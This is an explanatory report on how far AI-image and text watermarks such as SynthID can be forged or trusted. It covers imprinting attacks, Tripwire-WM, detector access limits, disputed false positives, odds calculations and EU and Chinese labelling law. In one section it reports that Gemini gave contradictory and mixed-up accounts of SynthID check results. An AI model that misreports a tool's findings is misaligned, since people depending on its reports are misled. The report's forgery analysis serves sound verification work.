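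An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that people can still read it after some bits have flipped. The redundancy normally forms a pattern that anyone can find. In 2024 Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Under the definition in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026), the key holder can still recover the message if the number of flipped bits stays below a limit.

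*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) uses such a code to set the signs of the numbers in a diffusion model's starting noise. The key is a list of secret checks. In the main experiments, each check covers three positions in the noise and might, for example, require the product of their signs to be positive. The program chooses signs that satisfy most of the checks.

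Random noise satisfies about half of the checks. Suppose the program satisfied all of them, and the detector then recovers the noise from the picture with 20% of the signs wrong. If the errors are independent, the share of checks that still hold is

$$\frac{1+(1-2\times 0.2)^3}{2}\approx 0.61.$$

With 1,000 independent checks, chance alone would almost never produce 61%, so the watermark is hard to remove. Even strong JPEG compression, which visibly blurred the pictures, reduced detection only from 100% to 94%.

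Gunn and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can tell watermarked pictures from ordinary ones if the code's output looks random. They also prove that, for any picture made independently of the key, the false positive rate stays below the limit the provider sets.

The randomness of the code depends on the unproven but widely studied assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard. It also requires larger settings than Gunn and colleagues used, and they warn against relying on their version where keeping the mark secret is critical. Fast attacks can detect the mark if each check uses two positions instead of three. Gunn and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect the mark, using 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 ordinary pictures, but it did no better than guessing on new pictures.

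None of this proves that the watermark is unforgeable. Gunn and colleagues write that adding a signature, as Christ and Gunn had suggested, would make the watermark provably resistant to spoofing, but they didn't build that version. Their only spoofing test used an attack that first trains a classifier to recognise the mark, which can't work if no classifier can learn to do so.

A forger can copy a mark without being able to recognise it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Reject and Report* that both imprinting and reprompting forge this watermark from a single picture. Copying the picture's noise also copies the hidden code, whose error correction then repairs mistakes in the copy. A forger who has the provider's own model makes fewer such mistakes because, as Lee and colleagues argue, a different model recovers the noise less accurately. Undetectability therefore protects against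 forgers who average many pictures or train on them, but not against those who copy the noise of a single picture.

Pseudorandom codes alone don't make a text watermark unforgeable either. Lin and colleagues explain that a model can't always choose a word that fits the code, so its answer only approximates the hidden bits. A completely different text might match those bits just as well, and the detector would accept it.

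### Tying the mark to the picture

A watermark that contained a description of its picture would fail if copied to another picture. Tripwire-WM, a scheme by Wang and colleagues, adds such a description to Gunn and colleagues' watermark or a similar one.

Those watermarks use only the signs of the numbers in the starting noise, so Tripwire-WM hides the description in their sizes. It first chooses the signs, which also encode a serial number, and uses that number and the key to generate ordinary random sizes. The model makes a draft picture from this noise, and a neural network condenses the draft's content into a short code. Tripwire-WM then writes the code into the sizes and generates the final picture. It needs the draft because the picture depends on the noise and can't be described before the noise exists.

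To write a 1, the program replaces a size with its mirror image in the ranking. A size of 0.39, which is larger than 30% of such values, becomes 1.04, which is larger than 70%. To write a 0, it leaves the size alone. The overall distribution of sizes stays the same, so the added description doesn't make the watermark easier to detect without the key.

The verifier recovers the noise, reads the serial number from the signs and regenerates the original sizes. It then compares the two sets of sizes to recover the hidden description. If the description matches the picture, the verifier accepts the picture as genuine. If the description is of a diving cat but the picture shows the moon landing, it reports a forgery. The serial number also identifies the picture that the forger copied.

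Ordinary edits such as compression change pixels but usually leave the content recognisable. They also make the recovered sizes less accurate. Tripwire-WM protects the description with an error-correcting code. If the description is too damaged to read, the verifier reports "unverified" rather than a forgery.

Wang and colleagues tested Tripwire-WM on pictures generated from captions in a standard collection, against forgers who had the provider's own image model. It accepted none of the imprinted forgeries and at most 1.8% of the reprompted ones. It accepted at least 99% of unedited genuine pictures, with a false positive rate of one in a million. After ordinary processing, it detected watermarks about as reliably as the original schemes did.

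An older scheme, SemBind, ties the signs themselves to the picture's content. In the same tests, it accepted up to 55% of imprinted forgeries and up to 46% of reprompted ones. When SemBind rejects a forgery, the result is the same as for a picture that never had a watermark, so the provider doesn't learn that somebody attempted a forgery.

Wang and colleagues' tests also cast doubt on Lee and colleagues' check, which compares the recovered noise with the original and had worked well in Lee and colleagues' own experiments. The version that measures the angle between the two noise patterns caught only 20–24% of reprompted forgeries made with that model, and it also flagged 97–98% of blurred genuine pictures. The version that compares small patches raised few false alarms but caught at most 21% of the forgeries.

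Tripwire-WM's results depend on keeping the network that describes pictures secret. A forger who had the network could search for a picture that looks different to people but that the network describes in the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the network's secrecy has no cryptographic guarantee. They also assume that the forger can't query the verifier.

Lin and colleagues report that Fairoze and other researchers designed a public image watermark in 2025 that signed a neural network's summary of the picture. The same researchers then showed that an attacker could easily find very different pictures with nearly the same summary. Property-preserving hashes could in principle replace the network, but the known ones compare pixels or other numbers directly and may be too slow for pictures.

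A description that survives blurring also has to leave out detail, so changing the name on a street sign or the number on a police car might not alter the description enough to trigger a report. The forgeries in the tests depicted something unrelated to the original, so the results don't show how Tripwire-WM handles small changes.

### Private detectors and limits on queries

Most providers keep their detector private to avoid the risks of a public one. Milis and colleagues measured how much this protects them. Their attackers started with answers written by people, 220 tokens long on average, and tried to make a detector accept them as watermarked. The detector had a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The attackers either had a small model reword the text or replaced up to 10% of it, word by word. The table shows the percentage of successful forgeries for watermarks with one key.

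| Watermark | Method | No detector | Yes-or-no answers | A score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's scheme | Rewording | 0.0 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Aaronson's scheme | Replacing words | 0.2 | 0.3 | 56.3 |
| Red-green | Rewording | 0.4 | 1.1 | 78.6 |
| Red-green | Replacing words | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

A detector that gives only a verdict barely helped these attackers. One that returns a p-value for the whole text is nearly as risky as one that scores every token, because the attacker can estimate a token's score by removing it and seeing how the p-value changes. A provider that opens its detector to the public should therefore return only a verdict.

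Limiting how often each account can query the detector adds some protection. An attacker with no better method can submit unrelated texts until one passes by chance, which takes about a thousand attempts at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At ten checks a day, that would take one account about 100 days.

But neither measure affects a forger who doesn't need the detector. The attackers in the table who had no detector also had no watermarked samples to learn from. Watermark stealing uses such samples, and imprinting needs only one watermarked picture, so both work even if the provider has never let anyone use its detector.

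Milis and colleagues propose a watermark with two keys. The model picks one at random to choose each token, and the provider publishes a detector for only one key. Genuine text scores about equally well on both keys, but a forger who uses the public detector raises only the public score, so the provider can look for a gap between the two scores. In their tests, the strongest forgeries passed the watermark check almost every time, but the gap exposed most of them.

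Checking for the gap wouldn't expose a forger who alters a few words of a genuine answer, because the rest of the text still carries both marks. A forger who learns the watermark from samples would probably reproduce both marks too. Only the provider can check for the gap, so outsiders still have to trust it.

### Keeping a log of outputs

A provider could also store everything its model produces and search this log when someone asks about a text. A forger would have no hidden pattern to learn or copy, so to get an offensive text into the log, they would have to make the model write it. If they change a few words of a genuine answer, the log still contains the original, and the provider can show which words differ.

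A log has to recognise near copies, or anyone could evade it by changing a comma. This lets an attacker have the model reword a person's essay so that the log identifies the original as machine-written. The log entry's timestamp could settle the dispute if the person can prove that their essay is older.

A large service could, it seems, store the starting noise for every picture, although Lee and colleagues consider it infeasible to store the original generation data at that scale. At two bytes per number, the noise for a Stable Diffusion 2.1 picture takes up about 33 kilobytes. A hundred billion pictures, roughly the number of images and videos that Google says it has marked, would need about 3.3 petabytes, which a large company could afford. Tripwire-WM avoids the need for this storage by regenerating the noise's original sizes from the serial number and the key.

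Privacy is probably a bigger obstacle, since the log would contain every user's conversations with the model. Storing only hashes would reveal less, but an ordinary hash can't be used to find near copies. The company would also have the conflict of interest that Fairoze and colleagues describe, because if accused, it could delete the entry that proves it responsible. Publishing a timestamped commitment to each day's log would expose later deletions, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether the company had left entries out when it made the log.

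## How much does a positive watermark check prove in practice?

A positive check proves a lot when there was already reason to suspect that a picture was AI-generated and forgeries of the mark are rare. It proves much less when someone checks ordinary photographs at random, or when someone had a motive to add the mark to a real one. Google's SynthID is the best example because anyone can now check for it and people have already disputed its results.

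### How far SynthID has spread

Google first offered SynthID to some of its cloud customers in August 2023. It had marked more than 10 billion items by May 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*), over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (Richardson and Kohli, 2026, *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*), and over 180 billion by October 2026 (Free Press Journal, *Google Opens SynthID Detector To All*). The total grew by roughly half a billion a day between May and October 2026.

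Other companies may account for part of the growth. OpenAI announced in May that images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API would carry SynthID (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026), and it extended this to audio in July. It was already attaching C2PA manifests to its images. NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao also use SynthID.

Google opened SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026, after limiting access to journalists, researchers and other selected users for more than a year. Mynavi News' *AI生成コンテンツの“透かし”をWebで確認 Google「SynthID Detector」一般公開* (2026) explains that the detector accepts pictures, videos and audio recordings but not text, and shows which segments of a video or recording carry the watermark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as the partners the detector covers, with Apple to follow.

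The check becomes more useful as more generators add the mark, because an AI picture is then more likely to carry it. But wider use also helps forgers, because they have more genuinely marked pictures to copy the mark from, and a forged mark does more damage once people are used to trusting it.

### What a positive result claims

A positive result means AI made or edited at least part of the image. According to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, Google said the watermark can't show whether AI created a whole image or only modified an existing one.

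Like the iPhone's photo app, Google Photos adds genuine marks to real photographs. Since February 2025, it has marked pictures edited with Reimagine, a generative AI tool. If a photographer used Reimagine to replace a grey sky above a protest, the detector could correctly report AI editing, and a government could misuse that report to deny that the protest took place. However, Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) says that some changes are too small to mark, such as a new colour for a small flower in the background.

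Berg (2026) complained to Google that its detector attributed authentic photographs to Google's AI after he edited them with masking tools in Adobe's Lightroom. Ordinary editing shouldn't add the watermark, and nobody seems to have tested his claim independently. If he is right, photojournalists who edit carefully would be more likely to face false accusations than people who post unedited snapshots.

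Programs that classify a picture by its appearance have a similar problem. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five of them on slightly retouched pictures. The share they labelled AI-generated ranged from 27%, for two of the programs, to 93%. A watermark detector should do better because retouching doesn't normally add a watermark, but the detector can't distinguish a retouched sky from an invented protest either.

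### Asking a chatbot about the watermark

Some disputed results came from Google's Gemini chatbot, which can run a SynthID check and describe the result in its own words. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored picture of a woman named Levy Armstrong crying. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about it three times. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI, then called the picture authentic, and finally contradicted its first answer by reporting that Google's AI hadn't made it.

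In July, Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning* that when he checked several files in one chat, Gemini appeared to mix up their results, which produced both false positives and false negatives.

The chatbot may have misreported what the watermark detector found, so these errors don't show that the detector failed. But someone who sees a screenshot of a chatbot's answer can't tell whether it matches the detector's result. The separate website shows that result directly, so a newspaper should run the check there instead of relying on a screenshot.

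### The claim that an outsider could insert the mark

In April 2026 a software developer who calls himself Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID's image watermark. He published code that he said could remove the mark from generated pictures or insert it into others. If the code can insert the mark, anyone who has it could make a real photograph look AI-generated to a watermark check.

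Google denied the claim, but the published denial covers only removal. Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that "it is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." A tool that is poor at removing the mark could still be able to insert it, because removal requires suppressing a signal that Google designed to survive damage, while insertion requires only adding enough of the signal to reach the detector's threshold.

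Despite the headline claim of removal, Aloshdenny said he couldn't delete the mark and had only disrupted the detector enough to make it fail. Weatherbed hadn't tried the code, but she doubted that it would let unskilled people remove or add the mark. No independent test of insertion seems to have been published, so the evidence on insertion consists of a developer's claim and a denial that doesn't address it.

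A researcher could test the attack fairly easily by using the code to insert the mark into 100 photographs, then submitting both the altered and the untouched versions to Google's detector. At around ten checks a day, this would take one account about 20 days. If the detector found the mark in 20 altered photographs and no untouched ones, that would be clear evidence that the attack works, though only about one time in five. Google could run the same test without a daily limit and publish the result.

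Academic research on forgery doesn't settle how much a positive check proves. The attacks that need only one marked picture were tested mostly on semantic watermarks, while SynthID adds its watermark to the finished picture. Other copying methods do target watermarks added that way, but success against one such watermark doesn't show how well an attack would work against SynthID.

Gowal and colleagues, who built the system, count forgery among the threats to it. They consider perfect security impossible and tried to make the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. They suggest, among other precautions, giving the encoder, the program that adds the mark, only to trusted customers. Each partner that runs the encoder on its own machines is another place someone could steal it from, and a thief could add the mark without reverse-engineering anything.

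### Photographs that were probably real

Full Fact's five cases are the best-documented disputed results from the public detector. The photographs included a Welsh election candidate holding posters with supporters, an MP on a tram and another MP's guide dog. Full Fact saw no evidence of AI editing in any of them. It calls them likely, rather than certain, false positives because it can't completely rule out a small accidental edit, such as automatic brightening. A Scottish councillor said he hadn't knowingly edited his picture but had posted it from his iPhone.

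There is no sign that anyone forged the marks. The politicians or their staff posted these pictures themselves, so a forger would have needed to alter the files before they went online. The politicians had no obvious reason to forge the marks, since the marks made their own campaign pictures look fake.

The detector's version for journalists gives more detail, but that didn't help much here. It reported "high confidence" for the councillor's picture of supporters in a car park and located the watermark in the trees behind them. In the guide dog's picture, it located the watermark in a patch of grass. These would be odd places for a deliberate edit. Grass and leaves contain a lot of fine, irregular detail, which might resemble the watermark by chance, though neither Google nor Full Fact offers this explanation.

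The five cases can't be used to estimate the false positive rate. Full Fact had monitored politicians' pictures for months with the journalists' version, and chose which pictures to run through the public tool partly because that version had already flagged them. Full Fact also doesn't say how many pictures it checked in total. The detector was often useful in this work, because Full Fact also found politicians' pictures that did appear to be AI-made.

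On 15 October, a Google update changed the five verdicts to "Unsure". The new message says AI may have made only a very small edit or someone may have tampered with the image. Google explained that its threshold is a compromise between missing AI pictures that someone has altered and flagging unmarked ones. After the update, the detector still described a Sinn Féin MP's picture from a care home as made or edited with Google's AI, although she said no AI was involved.

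"Unsure" is a fairer verdict for a faint signal, but it makes the tool less decisive. A lightly edited photograph with a weak genuine mark, an unmarked photograph, and a real photograph with a clumsily forged mark could all get the same answer. "Unsure" may be enough for a forger who only wants to cast doubt on a photograph.

### How forgeries change the odds

Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 disputed pictures, of which 100 came from a generator that adds a watermark and 900 are real photographs. The detector catches 90% of the generated pictures, giving 90 correct positives. Forgers have added a mark that passes the check to 5% of the real photographs, giving 45 incorrect positives. So 90 of the 135 positives, or two in three, are correct.

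In general, the probability that a positive is right is

$$P=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)\,\bigl[f+(1-f)\,\alpha\bigr]},$$

where π is the share of pictures that the generator made, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, *f* the share of real photographs with a forged mark that passes, and α the false positive rate for unforged photographs. In the example, π is 0.1, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05. The two-in-three result assumes that α is zero, so lowering the false positive rate can't improve it.

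Detecting a larger share of AI pictures hardly helps either. In tests that Rijo describes, the version of SynthID for partners detected 99.72% of marked pictures after various alterations, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Using 99.72% instead of 90% in the example raises the probability only from 67% to 69%.

The table shows the percentage of positive results that are correct, assuming for illustration that the detector catches 90% of the generator's pictures and wrongly flags one in a thousand unforged photographs. Google says in its FAQ for the public tool that false alarms occur "in very rare cases".

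| Pictures the generator made | No forgeries | 1% of real photographs forged | 5% of real photographs forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 45 | 15 |
| 1 in 10 | 99 | 90 | 66 |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9 | 99 | 95 |

The first row helps explain Google's remark about checking pictures without prior suspicion. If only one in a thousand pictures of politicians is AI-made, more than half of the positives will be wrong even when nobody forges a watermark.

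Businesses face the same problem when they check customers' pictures automatically. Richardson and Kohli describe a new Google service that helps businesses spot AI content, for purposes such as preventing insurance fraud. Suppose an insurer used a detector with the rates in the table, and one in a hundred claim photographs was AI-made. About one in ten flagged customers would have sent a real photograph. Asking flagged customers for more evidence would cause them some inconvenience, but automatically rejecting their claims would do them serious harm.

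Forgeries also limit how much any positive can change a checker's mind. In the example, with a false positive rate of one in a thousand and no forgeries, a positive would be 900 times as likely for a generated picture as for a real one. If 5% of real photographs carry forged watermarks, it is only about 18 times as likely. Even if a detector caught every AI picture and never flagged a picture without a watermark, the ratio could be no higher than 20, or 1/*f*.

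Nobody seems to have measured *f*, and 5% may be much too high for most kinds of picture. A forger has little reason to mark a stranger's holiday photographs. But forged marks are probably much more common on disputed pictures than on pictures in general, because forgers choose photographs that matter. Suppose one real photograph in a million carries a forged mark, and half of those become disputed, compared with one in ten thousand of the others. About 0.5% of disputed real photographs would then carry a forged mark, which is about 5,000 times the share among all real photographs.

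If one picture in ten is AI-made, a positive result is right at least 95% of the time only if forgeries and false alarms together affect no more than about one real photograph in 190.

Light AI editing makes a positive even weaker evidence that the pictured event never happened. If, in the first example, another 45 of the 900 real photographs carry a genuine mark because their owners used an AI editor, and the detector flags all of them, the total rises to 180 positives, of which only 90 are wholly generated pictures. The detector is correct about the edited photographs, but anyone who takes a positive to mean that the scene is invented will be wrong half the time.

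### What to check next

A second watermark check may add very little evidence. OpenAI's public checking tool partly reads the same trace as Google's, according to Centrum.cz's *Google pustil SynthID Detector ke každému a zdarma* (2026). If a forger has copied a SynthID mark from a ChatGPT picture onto a photograph, both tools may treat the copied mark as genuine. Centrum.cz also reports OpenAI's assurance that false positives are rare, but this doesn't mean that forgeries are rare.

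A manifest signed by OpenAI would be better evidence, because copying a watermark doesn't give the forger OpenAI's signing key. OpenAI's tool looks for both. If it finds a valid manifest and a watermark, and the two agree, the watermark is much less likely to be forged. But many genuine AI pictures have lost their manifests, so a missing manifest doesn't show that the watermark is forged.

The original file can help when the photographer is known. If the file from the camera has no mark but the copy circulating online does, somebody added the mark later, either by forging it or by editing the picture with AI. If the original also triggers the detector, a false positive or an edit made on the phone is more likely. Other frames from the same moment, or people who were there, can show that the event happened regardless of the detector's result.

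The picture's source matters too. In July 2026, a picture that appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it. If half of such unsourced pictures are AI-made, a positive result is right about 95% of the time, even if 5% of real photographs carry forged watermarks. The same result deserves far less confidence for a campaign photograph with a named photographer and a dozen witnesses, because such a photograph is much less likely to be AI-made.

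### What the law says about forged marks

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark their output, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. A watermark that anyone could forge would arguably not be reliable, but the article doesn't mention forgery. The marking duty also doesn't apply to a private person who puts a false mark on someone else's photograph, although that person may break laws against fraud or defamation.

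The duty to mark AI output has an exception for AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. Companies therefore don't have to mark a slightly brightened photograph, though they are allowed to. If they mark every small edit, more real photographs will test positive.

A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies meet the duty. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for combining signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single method was enough. Using both would also make forgery harder to hide, since someone who copied only the watermark would produce a picture without the matching signature.

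To comply with the Act, OpenAI also extended its provenance work to text in the EU on 5 October 2026. *Google rolls out public AI detection tool as watermarking race heats up* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, textGrain, as a watermark that subtly changes ChatGPT's choice of words, and reports that Anthropic has announced something comparable for its Claude models. Both companies warn that editing the text makes the marks less effective. The published forgeries of text watermarks used open models and other watermarking schemes, so they don't show how easily someone could forge OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

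China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels. They also forbid providing tools or services for doing so, and harming other people's rights through improper labelling. The last rule seems to cover someone who labels a real photograph as AI-generated to discredit it.

But forgers can also exploit the Chinese system. It requires AI services to put a label in the file's metadata and only encourages them to add a watermark. Unless the service signs the label, a forger can write a false one without estimating any secret pattern. Online platforms must check for the label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. A forged label on a real photograph could therefore lead a platform to label it as AI-generated.
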